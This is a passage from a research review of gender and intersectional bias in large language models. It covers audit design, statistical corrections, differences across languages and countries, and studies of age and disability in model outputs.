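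A model's bias can depend on the situation in a prompt as well as the wording. *Intersectional Bias in Japanese Large Language Models from a Contextualized Perspective* (Yanaka, He and colleagues, 2025) found that the same combination of attributes produced different biases in different contexts. A single scenario is therefore weak evidence of how a model treats a group in general.

### The cost of testing every combination

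Two genders, five age bands, ten disability categories, four kinds of place and ten languages make 4,000 combinations, often called cells. At 100 outputs per cell, an audit would need 400,000 outputs.

Even 100 outputs per cell may be too few. An interaction combines the sampling errors of four cells, so its margin of error in the shortlisting example would be about 19 points either way, and the interaction of −15 could be due to chance. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 1,460 outputs per cell, or 5.8 million for the whole audit.

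Researchers who only want to study pairs of attributes need far fewer outputs. Each pairing of a gender with an age band occurs in 400 of the 4,000 cells, so the full audit would give it 40,000 outputs. A fractional design uses only a balanced selection of cells. Here, 200 cells are enough for every pair of values to appear equally often, which reduces the audit to 20,000 outputs and still leaves 1,000 for each pairing of a gender with a disability category.

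Testing only some combinations of attributes makes some effects impossible to tell apart. Suppose a researcher studies gender, age and disability, with two values each, but tests only four groups: young women without a disability, older women with a disability, older men without a disability and young men with a disability. If the model treats older disabled people worse than age and disability separately predict, the results will look like a penalty for women, because the only older disabled people tested are women.

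*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) had five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, rank four applicants at a time. It used a Graeco-Latin square, a fractional design that spread racial groups evenly over four levels of application quality and four positions in the list. The design also made the purpose of the test less obvious. When the four applications were identical except for the names, the models ranked them as equal every time.

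### Pooling small groups

Another remedy is to let small groups borrow information from the rest of the data. Social epidemiologists do this with a method called MAIHDA, which *A tutorial for conducting intersectional multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity* explains. As *Intersectionality and benefit receipt* notes, the method pulls estimated interactions towards the average to reduce false alarms in small groups. In its simplest form, the pooled estimate is

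$$I_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2}\, I$$

where $\tau$ is how much true interactions typically vary between groups and $s$ is the standard error for this group. If both are 5 points, an observed interaction of −15 becomes −7.5. With a quarter of the data, $s$ doubles to 10 and the estimate becomes −3.

Pooling therefore has a serious drawback, because the pooled estimate may make a small group look ordinary even when the model treats it badly. Pooling also doesn't guarantee few false alarms. Rahul and colleagues built 30 artificial datasets with whole-number answers and no planted interactions, and MAIHDA flagged at least one pair in 29 of them. Rounding itself does create a few real departures, however.

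When an important group is small, it may be better to generate more data about it. Rahul and colleagues had too few people in 47 pairings of caste and class, so they made four versions of individual descriptions, changing only the caste label (Brahmin or Dalit) and the class label (rich or poor). Comparing these versions, they found a clear interaction between caste and class in 12 of the 13 models, which the main test had missed.

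### Correcting for many tests

With the usual 5% threshold, 738 tests would produce about 37 false alarms even if there were no interactions. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, limits the chance of even one false alarm by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 0.007%. A less strict approach limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged results that are false alarms.

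Correcting for multiple comparisons can change a study's overall conclusion. None of the 36 comparisons that Vohra and Ravikiran planned for hiring, lending and medical triage remained significant after correction. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) made 1,386 comparisons across 17 models, covering four racial groups and both sexes, and none remained significant after correction.

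The models may still treat groups differently. The pain ratings were precise enough to rule out differences of more than one point on a ten-point scale, but in a first study of four models, Young and Matthews could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in opioid decisions. They also compared every group with White men. A difference between a Black woman and a White man combines the effects of race, sex and any interaction between them, so these comparisons can't isolate the interaction.

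### Names signal more than gender

A name used to indicate gender can also suggest race or class. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) write in *AgentFairBench* that no test based on names can fully separate race from social class and familiarity. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) adds regional origin and the period when a family immigrated. An apparent interaction between gender and race could therefore be partly an effect of class.

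One solution is to choose names that vary in only one of these respects. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), a study in Chile, used class-neutral names such as Carla and Rodrigo to test gender alone. A separate test varied both gender and social status, using first names and surnames typical of high or low status.

Elite surnames also tend to be uncommon, which makes it hard to separate the effect of status from that of rarity. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) therefore included rare Chilean surnames with no particular status as a control. In an earlier phase of that research, GPT-5.4 Mini associated elite surnames with status without noticeably favouring applicants who had them. It gave people with elite surnames an average 73% probability of belonging to a prestigious institution, compared with 56% for people with common ones, but when it scored applicants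 for academic selection, the two groups differed by only 0.002 points.

Using several names per group also helps, as Young and Matthews recommend. If "Carla" is the only woman's name in a test, nobody can tell whether the model is responding to the gender or to that particular name.

Even well-chosen names test only one way of conveying gender. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of indicating a user's gender: a name, a direct statement and a record of earlier conversations. GPT-5.2 and two smaller models each gave medical, legal and salary advice. In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, at least two cues produced clear gender gaps in opposite directions.

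An audit using a single cue would have differed from the majority of cues on the direction of the gender gap 22.6% of the time. Names always matched the majority on gender, which is reassuring for studies that rely on them. But the majority isn't necessarily right, and an earlier conversation may be closer to how a chatbot learns about its user.

### A reversal in eating disorder diagnoses

*Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, cited earlier for its anorexia finding, shows why combinations of attributes matter and how hard they are to interpret. The study covered all 192 combinations of two genders, four ethnic groups, three age groups, two income levels, two levels of English and two kinds of place. Each combination appeared in six vignettes, one with clear and one with ambiguous signs of anorexia in each of three writing styles. Ten models, including GPT-3.5,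 GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, gave one diagnosis for each of the 1,152 vignettes.

Nearly all the models diagnosed anorexia every time the signs were clear. When the signs were ambiguous, the models diagnosed it in 17.5% of women and 29.8% of men. The odds ratio for women compared with men was 0.43 after adjusting for the other attributes.

The pattern reversed for Latine patients (a gender-neutral term for Latino and Latina). The models diagnosed anorexia in 99 of 720 Latine women (13.8%) but only 7 of 720 Latine men (1%). Across the other three ethnic groups, the published percentages imply rates of about 19% for women and 39% for men. Because the direction reverses, this interaction doesn't depend on the choice of scale.

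The interaction between gender and ethnicity had an odds ratio of 52.99 (95% confidence interval 23.29 to 120.58). This figure is the ratio of women's odds to men's among Latine patients, divided by the same ratio among White patients. It does not mean that Latine women were 53 times as likely as Latine men to get the diagnosis. Among White patients, women's odds were 0.33 times men's, so among Latine patients they were about 17 times men's (0.33 × 52.99).

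The interval is wide because the estimate depends on just seven diagnoses among Latine men. Seven more would have cut the odds ratio roughly in half, while raising that group's rate only from 1% to 2%. The result is less sensitive to a few extra diagnoses when measured in percentage points. Women's rate was about 13 points above men's among Latine patients and about 20 points below it among the others, an interaction of roughly 33 points.

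Estimation is even harder when a cell is empty. White women received no diagnoses of depression in 720 cases, while about half of White men were diagnosed with it. Because of the zero, the researchers could not reliably estimate how gender and ethnicity combined for that diagnosis. It is also odd that ten such different models all produced zero, so the result needs to be replicated with other vignettes.

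Asking for a single diagnosis probably exaggerated the differences. The models ran at a temperature of 0.1. If a model choosing between two diagnoses gave anorexia a probability of 52% for a man and 48% for a woman, that setting would change those probabilities to 69% and 31%. A list of possible diagnoses might have looked almost the same for both patients.

A lower rate of anorexia diagnoses is not necessarily a worse result for women either. About 45% of women and 21% of men were diagnosed with neither anorexia nor depression, and some of them may have been diagnosed with a different eating disorder. In the published example of an ambiguous vignette, the patient has lost their appetite after a stressful event, denies being preoccupied with food or weight, and has no apparent problem with body image, so anorexia isn't clearly the right diagnosis, whatever the patient's gender.

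The 720 outputs in each group also come from only 72 vignettes, all based on one condition, so the reversal might not appear with other patients' stories. Schnepper, Roemmel and colleagues (2025) used more varied material in *Exploring Biases of Large Language Models in the Field of Mental Health*. They made four versions of each of 30 published cases of anorexia or bulimia, with a man or a woman living with a male or female partner. In late 2023, GPT-4 rated the men's mental quality of life slightly lower than the women's, at 12.8 versus 15.1 on a scale from 0 to 100.

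Schnepper and colleagues found no significant interaction between gender and sexual orientation. But the confidence interval ran from −2.2 to 6.0 points, so the study could have missed an interaction larger than the gender gap.

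## Differences between languages and countries

Most of the tests described so far used English prompts, and many took American statistics as their baseline. People in Delhi or Lagos may write to the same models in Hindi or Yoruba, and may have different expectations from Americans about who usually cooks, teaches or waits tables. In September 2026, Kazemi and colleagues, in a team led from the World Bank, examined differences between languages and countries in *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*.

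### Local opinion, direct answers and stories

The survey described earlier, which asked who usually fills 22 roles ranging from engineering to grocery shopping, covered 260 people in Kenya, 205 in India, 200 in Nigeria and 30 in the United States. In all four countries, respondents said women usually look after the elderly and men usually do engineering and handicrafts. India differed from the other countries on service jobs. Indian respondents saw secretaries and waiters as mostly men and were close to neutral on hairdressers, while Americans saw secretaries and hairdressers as mostly women.

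The researchers put the same questions to eight models, then asked them for video scripts, podcasts and other media. These requests described, for example, "an Indian person" in one of the roles and did not mention gender. The five general-purpose models' direct answers closely followed local opinion and implied that men fill the 22 roles 44% of the time. In the media these models wrote, men filled the roles 66% of the time. For cooks, the share of men rose from 16% to 79%.

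The next table shows the share of men in some of the roles for all eight models, so its figures for cooks are slightly different.

| Role | Direct answers | Stories and other media |
|---|---|---|
| Cook | 21% | 74% |
| Playing with children | 17% | 63% |
| Looking after the elderly | 11% | 43% |
| Primary school teacher | 7% | 38% |
| Doctor | 70% | 58% |
| Engineer | 82% | 76% |
| Legislator | 86% | 67% |

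The share of men fell for doctors, engineers and legislators. The scoring explains part of this, because it counts a script without a clear main character as half male and half female, which pulls every role towards 50%. It can't explain the result for cooks, where the share of men rose from well below 50% to well above it.

The size of the shift depended heavily on the language.

| Country and language | Direct answers | Stories and other media |
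|---|---|---|
| India, Hindi | 50.5% | 84.4% |
| Nigeria, Yoruba | 39.1% | 71.9% |
| Kenya, Swahili | 46.6% | 62.4% |
| Nigeria, Hausa | 40.8% | 50.3% |
| United States, English | 41.1% | 51.3% |
| Kenya, English | 44.9% | 51.3% |
| Nigeria, English | 43.0% | 51.3% |
| India, English | 46.6% | 51.3% |

The shift in Swahili was about two and a half times the shift for Kenya in English. The shift in Hausa was about the same size as the shift for Nigeria in English and was not statistically significant. In English, the shift was significant only for the United States. The four local languages average 67% men and English 51%, so the overall figure of 66% overstates the share of men an English speaker would get. It also conflicts less than it seems to with the English-language studies in which most invented workers were women.

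### How reliable is the shift?

The survey has weaknesses. It included only 30 Americans, and its Facebook advertisements reached people who were younger, more urban and more educated than the general population of their countries. Only 47 people answered in Hausa, and 23% of them were women. But these problems affect only the comparison with local opinion. The male shift is the difference between a model's answers and its own stories, so it doesn't depend on the survey.

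The difference in scales between answers and stories, mentioned earlier, is a more serious problem. To get percentages, Kazemi and colleagues treated "most often men" as 75% men, although someone might use that phrase for 60% or 90%. When they put answers and stories on the same three-point scale, the strictest significance test gave a p-value of 0.053, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The direction of the shift is therefore more certain than its size, and the researchers advise against reading the percentages as exact.

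The direct questions were also in English except for the name of the role, whereas the requests for stories were entirely in the local language. The large shift in Hindi therefore combines a change of format with a change of language. Comparing stories with stories avoids this and still leaves a gap of 33 points between Hindi and English.

The wording of some prompts may also have affected the results. In the published Hindi example, the word for "person" is grammatically masculine whoever it refers to, and the verb agrees with it, which could make a model more likely to choose a man. The published Hausa example is a request for a story about several Nigerians working as doctors. A story about a group is less likely to have a single main character, so this wording could hide a tendency to choose men. But each example is only one of many prompts.

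The Yoruba translation of "cook" confused the word with "police officer". The error matters because cooks showed the largest shift, but it can't account for most of that shift. Even if a quarter of the stories had been about Yoruba police officers, all of them men, the share of men in the rest would still be 72%.

The software that identified each character's gender is hardest to check in the languages that matter most here. To check it, two people read 160 scripts from all the languages in English translation, and both settled on a gender in only 71 of them. Yoruba and Swahili use the same pronoun for "he" and "she", so a translator has to choose one, and a wrong choice would mislead the two readers.

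### Do the models copy film and television?

Kazemi and colleagues suggest that the models reproduce the casting of films and television. The earlier figure of about 75% men comes from a 2020 review by Ward and Grower, and the gap is wider in some jobs. Women were 30% of the doctors on American prime-time television and 22% in family films. In a set of films from several countries, women were 6% of professors and 10% of political officials, but 78% of nurses. In 232 Nigerian films, 18% of the female characters had paid work.

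The resemblance is loose, since the models' average of 66% is below 75% and only nine of the 22 roles reached that level. The doctors in their outputs were 58% men, which is more balanced than American television.

This explanation also doesn't fit the English results. In one analysis of American film and television, 80.5% of working characters were men, so a model that reproduced its training data would write mostly male characters in English too. But the English stories had nearly equal numbers of women and men. Post-training raised the share of women in OLMo's English stories, and it may have less effect in Hindi or Yoruba. That would explain the difference between languages, but nobody has tested it on these models.

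### When grammar requires a gender

In English, "The doctor arrived" leaves the doctor's gender open, and "they" can keep it open for the rest of the story. Spanish requires a choice between *el médico* and *la médica*. In Hindi, the verb ending often shows the gender. Many such languages also have a masculine generic, a masculine form that can refer to a mixed group or to someone whose gender is unknown. A masculine word in these languages is weaker evidence of a male default than "he" is in English, because the writer may not mean a man.

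Translation models sometimes have to choose a gender that the original text doesn't specify. *ConGA* (2026) tested two systems on English sentences that left a person's gender open, and both mostly chose masculine forms when translating into a language that marks gender. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (2026) tested translation from Basque, which has no grammatical gender, into languages such as Spanish and French. Every system tended to choose masculine job titles. Differences in how many men and women do each job explained this only to a limited extent.

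*EuroGEST* (2025) separates stereotypes from a language's ordinary use of the masculine by measuring that use first, since Spanish or Polish, for example, may use the masculine more than English does. It estimates how often a model prefers the masculine version of a sentence in each language, then checks whether a stereotype changes the rate. If the ordinary rate is 60% and the rate for sentences about being neat is 45%, the model leans 15 points towards women on neatness. In every language tested, the models preferred the masculine less often for traits associated with women. This method isolates stereotypes well, but it subtracts the male default, which is the general preference for the masculine.

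Avoiding gender is also harder in these languages. *GRUFF* (2026) found that models writing German almost always used the right pronouns for masculine and feminine nouns. For gender-neutral nouns, the models almost never used new neutral pronouns such as *xier* unless the text already contained one, so a German story has no convenient equivalent of singular "they".

Grammar can't be the main reason for the differences between the four local languages, however. Yoruba has no grammatical gender, but 72% of the characters in its stories were men. Hausa distinguishes masculine from feminine, and the characters in its stories were evenly split between men and women.

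### Shared stereotypes and local ones

Translating an English test is risky, as the mislabelled French and Arabic health messages showed, and it carries over stereotypes that may mean little elsewhere. For *SHADES* (Mitchell, Al-Ali and colleagues, 2025), native and fluent speakers of 16 languages instead wrote down stereotypes they knew, translated one another's, and noted where people would recognise them. The dataset contains 304 stereotypes from 37 regions. Those about gender were by far the most widely shared. Counting each language version separately, 1,129 gender stereotypes were familiar in at least two regions, compared with 267 about people from a particular place.

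Each stereotype comes with a contrasting sentence, such as "boys like blue" and "girls like blue". In English, a researcher can often make the contrast by changing one word. In French, changing *les femmes sont gentilles* ("women are nice") to a sentence about men also changes the adjective to *gentils*. To compare sentences that may differ in several places, Mitchell and colleagues used the score

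$$\frac{1}{|S|}\log P(S \mid B) - \frac{1}{|C|}\log P(C \mid B)$$

Here $B$ is the two sentences' shared opening, $S$ is the set of tokens found only in the stereotype, and $C$ is the set found only in the contrast. Dividing by the number of tokens keeps a sentence from being at a disadvantage just because it is longer. If the sentences differ in a single word, and the model assigns a probability of 3% to the stereotype's word and 2% to the contrast's, the score is about 0.41.

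The largest Qwen2 model averaged 0.43 on Chinese stereotypes about women, the highest result in a comparison of Qwen2 and Llama 3 in English and Chinese. Llama 3 averaged −0.11 on Chinese stereotypes about men, a slight lean towards the contrasting sentences. These models are old, and the evaluation was only a demonstration of the SHADES dataset. SHADES has no languages from sub-Saharan Africa, so it can't help explain the results for Yoruba, Swahili or Hausa.

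Grammar still limits how researchers can use the dataset. *The Missing Minimal Pair* (2026) used only sentences in which nothing but the group changes, so it dropped stereotypes such as "working women can't be good mothers", where "mothers" would have to change too. This requirement and a rule about word order left 194 of the 304 stereotypes in English and 166 in Spanish. The requirement easily excludes sentences about motherhood, although they are central to how people stereotype women.

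Tests on stories find the same mixture of shared and local stereotypes in newer models. Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026), in *StereoTales*, collected about 650,000 stories in ten languages from 23 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Each prompt gave one fact about the main character, such as a job, and the researchers recorded what else the model added. They looked for pairs of attributes with a high lift:

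$$\text{Lift}(a,b) = \frac{P(b \mid a)}{P(b)}$$

The study kept only pairs with a lift of at least 2, where lift is a group's share of the characters with some attribute divided by its share of all characters. If 40% of all characters are women but 90% of those in administrative support are, the lift is 2.25. The link between administrative support and women had a lift of at least 2 in all ten languages. But when models produced a harmful stereotype of any kind, about half the time it appeared in only one or two languages.

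If 60% of a model's characters are women, even a job done only by women has a lift of 1.67, which is below the threshold, so the test would miss it. The people who rated the stereotypes for harm were all from the UK and may not have recognised some that are harmful elsewhere.

### Prompt language or named country?

A question in Hindi about an Indian doctor differs from a question in English about an American one in both language and country. To separate their effects, researchers have to change the language while keeping the country the same, and then the reverse.

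Kazemi and colleagues designed their study to measure the effect of naming a country, but their published table can't be used to measure it. The share of men in the English stories is 51.3% for all four countries. Percentages from separate sets of thousands of stories would be unlikely to match to a tenth of a point, so the researchers probably pooled the sets. If so, the English figure for India also includes stories about Americans, Kenyans and Nigerians.

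The language must still have made some difference. If the English stories about Indians, Nigerians and Kenyans had contained as high a share of men as the stories in Hindi, Yoruba and Swahili, the pooled share of men in the English stories would have been at least 55%, even if every American character had been a woman.

Forcada Rodríguez, Perez-de-Viñaspre and colleagues (2025), in *Colombian Waitresses y Jueces canadienses*, separated the effects of language and country more cleanly. Their prompts asked for job suggestions for a friend who had just lost a job and might have to return home. They varied the friend's pronouns, country of origin and current country, and wrote the prompts in English, Spanish and German. All three languages included prompts about a friend living in the United States, so the researchers could change only the language. The Spanish prompts covered Spain, Mexico and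 the United States, so the researchers could also change only the country.

Language had a significant effect on how evenly the models distributed jobs, while the current country had a smaller effect that varied between models. The country of origin also mattered, as some models often suggested low-status jobs associated with women for women from Costa Rica and Morocco, and high-status jobs for men from Western countries. All five models were versions of Llama 2 or Llama 3. Because the pronouns indicated the friend's gender, the results concern stereotypes rather than male defaults.

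Spanish prompts gave the most balanced suggestions, even though Spanish often marks gender. Forcada Rodríguez and colleagues suggest that models may give pronouns less weight in Spanish because its speakers usually leave them out. Latxa, a Llama 2 model with extra training in Basque, gave more stereotyped suggestions in English than the original Llama 2 model. Training on a language without grammatical gender, such as Basque, evidently doesn't remove gender stereotypes.

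Sun (2026), in *From Language to Country to Valence*, seems to contradict the finding on Spanish. Six older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, filled gaps in Reddit posts by choosing between a stereotype and its opposite. In Spanish, a sentence beginning *ella es* ("she is") would give away the feminine form of the job title. Sun therefore left both the person and the job blank, so the model had to choose between "he" with the masculine title and "she" with the feminine one. Each model chose ten times. If it picked the stereotype $X$ times, its score was

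$$B = \frac{2\,|X - 5|}{10}$$

The average gender score was 0.310 in Spanish, 0.285 in German, 0.250 in French and 0.247 in English. The score measures only how consistent the choices are, so three stereotypical choices out of ten score 0.4, the same as seven. Spanish could therefore have the highest score without having the most stereotyped answers. Making ten choices by coin toss would give 0.246 on average, almost exactly the English result.

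Sun also compared countries that share a language. On gender, posts from Australian forums scored 0.294 and posts from Canadian ones 0.200, a wider gap than between any two of the languages. Mexico and Spain were much closer, at 0.319 and 0.301. However, the posts from each country covered different topics, which may explain the gaps.

### Stories from South African names

A name can suggest a country without the prompt mentioning one. In *Insidious by Design*, McKenna and Tshuma (2026) gave ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot two unfinished English sentences, one about a character getting out of bed and one about a character collecting a matric certificate, South Africa's school-leaving qualification. They used 12 names chosen to suggest different South African communities. They read the 96 stories closely, comparing the characters' surroundings, plans and relationships, and did not count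 anything.

Researchers found that language models' stories described women through their feelings and family ties, and men through their plans and positions in institutions. Grok's story about Schalk, an Afrikaner man, gives him a full bursary to study mechanical engineering. Its story about Nompilo Tshuma, a Black woman, is about a message from a former lover and mentions no career. In nearly all the stories, fathers were restrained, and often described as "stoic", while mothers cried and embraced their children.

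Close reading can pick up differences that a count of men and women would miss, since both Schalk and Nompilo are main characters. Without counts, though, it is hard to know how many stories departed from the pattern. Schalk and Nompilo differ in race as well as gender, and ChatGPT's Mthokozisi, a Black man, has a notebook with a business idea but still has to overcome hardship. The two Grok stories also seem to continue different sentences, since a bursary follows naturally from collecting a certificate, and a message from an old lover follows naturally from getting out of bed. A fairer test would compare several stories for each name, using the same sentence and names from the same community.

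The 12 names included the researchers' own. ChatGPT placed "Sioux McKenna" in a New York apartment overlooking Central Park, thinking about a mysterious man. When McKenna repeated the prompt from her own account, the character became a researcher in Makhanda, South Africa, working on students' theses. Information about the user had changed the character's country and given her a career, which a test run from new accounts would not have shown.

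## Older women and women with disabilities

A large study of age found that language models portray women as slightly younger than men in the same job. There is less evidence on women with disabilities, because researchers who study disability often leave gender out or pool women with other groups.

### Younger women online

*Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) compared the ages of women and men in nearly 1.4 million images and videos from sources such as Google, Wikipedia, IMDb, Flickr and YouTube. Women looked younger than men in every collection. People or software estimated many of the ages from faces, but for some celebrities the researchers knew the birth date and the date of the photograph.

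| Images | Source of the ages | How much younger women were |
|---|---|---|
| Celebrities on IMDb | Birth dates | 6.5 years |
| Celebrities in Google Images | Birth dates | 5.4 years |
| Celebrities on Wikipedia | Birth dates | 3.3 years |
| People on a range of websites | Software estimates | 5.1 years |

Celebrities aren't typical workers, so the comparison with census data is more useful. In the United States, working women and men don't clearly differ in age. In service and production jobs, women were older than men in every census year the researchers checked, but the men looked older in Google Images of people in those jobs. The researchers could not check individual occupations because the available census figures give women's and men's ages only for broad industries.

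The age gap they report is wider on average for jobs with higher status and pay, but the correlations are only about 0.1, so status and pay account for about 1% of the variation in the gap across jobs.

The same association appears in text. The researchers scored 3,495 occupations and social roles in nine language models, on one line from female to male and another from young to old. Roles scored as more male also tended to score as older, with a correlation of 0.87 in GPT-2 Large (2019). Two of the same researchers later found a far weaker link between masculine and abstract words. Part of the correlation between gender and age may come from how the researchers defined the age line. For the older models based on fixed word vectors, they used "adult", "senior" and "elder" for the old end. "Senior" also describes rank, so the line may measure authority as well as age. The result held with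 longer word lists, but those also included "senior".

An experiment with 459 Americans tested the effect of Google Images, not a chatbot. One group searched for pictures of people in various occupations, uploaded one for each, and estimated the average age of people in that job. A control group searched for unrelated things, such as apples and guitars, before estimating the same ages. Compared with the control group's estimates, those of people who had uploaded a picture of a woman were 1.75 years lower, and those of people who had uploaded a picture of a man were 0.64 years higher. The paper also reports a gap of 5.46 years between the two uploading groups, which is hard to reconcile with shifts that add up to about 2.4 years. Participants chose their own pictures, so those who already associated a job with young people may have been more likely to pick a woman.

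### The ages in ChatGPT's résumés

In June 2024, Guilbeault and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write résumés for 54 occupations, using 16 women's names and 16 men's names chosen to be similar in popularity, ethnicity and the age they suggest. The model wrote 20 résumés for each combination of name and occupation, 34,560 in total. Another 5,000 came from prompts without a name. The figure of "more than 34,500" in Stanford University's *Researchers uncover AI bias against older working women* excludes these.

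On average, the women were 1.6 years younger than the men, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.9 years less relevant experience. When ChatGPT chose the name and gender itself, the women were 1.3 years younger. These gaps are smaller than those in the table above and too small to notice in a single résumé.

Some of the prompts gave neither a name nor a gender, so they test for a male default. The applicants in the resulting résumés were older than the named women and younger than the named men. ChatGPT therefore did not treat an unspecified applicant like a man with respect to age. It may have treated these applicants as a mixture of men and women.

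The researchers then asked ChatGPT to score the résumés from 1 to 100. Older applicants scored higher, and age helped men more than women. To measure this, they used a regression that can be written, leaving out the adjustments for name and occupation, as

$$\text{score} = a + b \times \text{age} + c \times \text{male} + d \times (\text{male} \times \text{age})$$

where "male" is 1 for a man and 0 for a woman. The interaction, $d$, was 0.04, so each extra year of age was worth 0.04 points more to a man than to a woman. Between the ages of 30 and 60, the man would gain 1.2 points on the woman. That is little on a 100-point scale, but the fitted scores all fell between about 94 and 98, so an employer who interviewed only the top scorers could end up with a different shortlist.

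Young women scored higher than young men, and men scored higher than women only at older ages. An audit limited to entry-level jobs could therefore miss a disadvantage for older women. The audit described earlier, in which most recent models favoured women, was limited in this way.

However, ChatGPT was scoring résumés it had written itself, so this was not a gender swap test. The résumés for older men may have described better careers as well as longer ones. Stanford University's account says that older men did best even when their résumés were based on "the same initial information" as women's, but this refers to the prompts, not the finished résumés. The result shows what can happen when the same model writes and scores job applications. It is weaker evidence of how ChatGPT would judge a real woman and a real man, both aged 60, with the same career.

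### Care notes about people in their eighties

Some social workers now use language models to summarise long case notes, and a summary that leaves out a health problem could affect how much help someone gets. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) tested such summaries using notes on 617 people who received care from a London local authority and whose average age was 82.5. The published examples mention dementia and poor mobility, so many of the women were probably both old and disabled.

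Rickman had Llama 3 correct the spelling and punctuation of each note and then write a version with the gender changed. He left out notes that would not make sense after the change, such as those mentioning a mastectomy, and dropped pairs whose sentences no longer matched in length. Four models then summarised both versions of each note at six length settings, producing 29,616 summaries. The models were Llama 3 8B and Google's Gemma 7B, both from 2024, and BART and T5, both from 2019.

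Rickman scored the tone of each summary and counted words related to physical health, mental health, appearance and subjective judgements such as "rude". He also compared how often each word appeared for women and for men, and counted a difference only if it passed two statistical tests. Before starting, he tested three tone-scoring tools on the original notes. He dropped one that gave different scores to notes that differed only in gender, because it might have shown a gender gap in a model that had none.

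Llama 3's summaries showed no significant gender differences on any measure. BART and T5 showed some, and Gemma showed the most. Gemma's summaries of men were more negative and more often mentioned physical and mental health problems. *Study*, a news report on the research (Shein, 2025), lists some of the words that differed. "Disabled", "unable" and "complex" appeared more often for men, while "despite" appeared more often for women, who were described as managing well despite their impairments. One pair of summaries described the man as having "a complex medical history" and the woman as "living in a townhouse".

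Councils allocate care according to need, so a blunt list of problems in a care assessment can help the person it describes. Gemma's gentler wording about women could therefore leave a woman with less help, although Rickman did not test whether social workers would decide differently after reading it. A test that treated negative language as a sign of bias would instead show Gemma to be harsher on men.

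Shein says that more than half of England's councils use AI systems that may play down women's needs. Rickman tested four openly available models, not the councils' own software, and Gemma and Llama 3 differed so much that one model's results are a poor guide to another's. The study included no younger people, so it can't show whether the gap between women and men grows with age.

### Guessing the gender of a disabled user

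Much of the research on disability doesn't mention women. In *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles*, Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher (2026) had GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mixtral write social media posts as people with conditions such as blindness, autism or depression. At least 96% of each model's posts were positive in tone, whereas 53% of real Reddit posts by disabled people were negative. Words such as "pain", "doctor", "job" and "money" were much more typical of the real posts. Part of the difference may arise because people often write to a support forum when something has gone wrong. The prompts never gave a gender, so the study can't show whether the models idealise disabled women more than disabled men.

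Hari, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Asking?*, tested whether mentioning a disability changes the gender that a model guesses for a user. They used an existing set of questions on education, finance, healthcare, hospitality, media and technology. Each question had a neutral version and nine that mentioned different types of disability. Eight open models, with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, had to guess the user's gender, income, education, location and cultural background by choosing between two labels for each, such as "male" and "female" or "urban" and "rural".

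The instructions offered no "unknown" option, so a model could abstain only by disobeying them. On average, the models still declined to guess the gender for more than half of the neutral questions. Larger models guessed more often. Hari and colleagues see this as a sign of stronger bias, but larger models may be better at following instructions.

Llama 3.1 8B guessed "male" in 83.1% of its answers to neutral questions, and Ministral 8B did so in 73.7%. The paper's text describes these figures as shares of all questions, but its charts show shares of answers, excluding refusals. A model that answered 44% of the gender questions, the average rate, and guessed "male" in 83% of those answers would have guessed "male" for only a little over a third of all the gender questions.

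Other models behaved very differently. Whenever Qwen 2.5 3B guessed a gender, it guessed "male", whether or not the question mentioned a disability. The larger Qwen 2.5 72B guessed "male" less than 10% of the time. The study therefore shows strong defaults in both directions.

Questions that mentioned sensory processing and cognitive disorders produced the clearest shift towards women. Only 15.3% of Llama 3.3 70B's guesses were "male", and 6.4% of Llama 3.2 3B's. Unlike some other models, however, these two did not guess "male" for most neutral questions, and Llama 3.2 3B seldom guessed a gender.

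Hari and colleagues report that learning and neurological disorders moved the guesses back towards men, but this is true only in comparison with other disabilities. In both models they cite, the guesses were still less male than for neutral questions.

| Share of guesses that were "male" | Neutral | Learning disorders | Neurological disorders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.1% | 63.7% | 69.3% |
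| Ministral 8B | 73.7% | 70.0% | 52.6% |

The researchers suggest that the models are following real patterns of diagnosis, because doctors identify autism and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) more often in boys. But this explanation conflicts with how the categories are defined. *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models* (Panda, Yadav and Malviya, 2026) uses the same nine categories and lists autism and ADHD under sensory processing and cognitive disorders, the category that shifted guesses most clearly towards women.

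The topic of a question often affected the models' guesses more than the disability did. The models guessed "male" more often for questions about technology, healthcare and finance, and "female" more often for questions about education and hospitality. Whatever the topic or disability, they nearly always guessed that the user was urban, Western and highly educated. Those guesses may be sensible for questions written in English, with only two labels to choose from. They would matter if a model relied on them when answering, for example by suggesting a specialist clinic to a woman who lives hours away from one, but Hari and colleagues did not test the models' answers.

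The study also analysed each attribute separately. Llama 3.2 3B, for example, guessed that the user had a low income for 93.2% of questions that mentioned a mobility impairment, but the results don't show whether it also guessed that those users were women. The study therefore shows that mentioning a disability can change which gender a model guesses, but it doesn't show how models treat women with disabilities.

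### Invented hiring managers

Phutane, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *ABLEIST*, did include disabled women. They had six models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B, write 2,820 conversations between two hiring managers about a candidate for a job as a schoolteacher or software developer. Every candidate was 35 and had five years' experience. The 47 candidate profiles varied in disability (blindness, cerebral palsy or autism), gender (man, woman or transgender), nationality and caste.

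The researchers checked GPT-5's labels against their own, then used it to label most of the conversations for eight kinds of harm. Five, such as doubting that the candidate can work independently, are specific to disability. The other three, which can affect any marginalised group, are tokenism (valuing someone mainly for the sake of diversity), calling someone inspiring because of their identity, and crediting them with extraordinary abilities.

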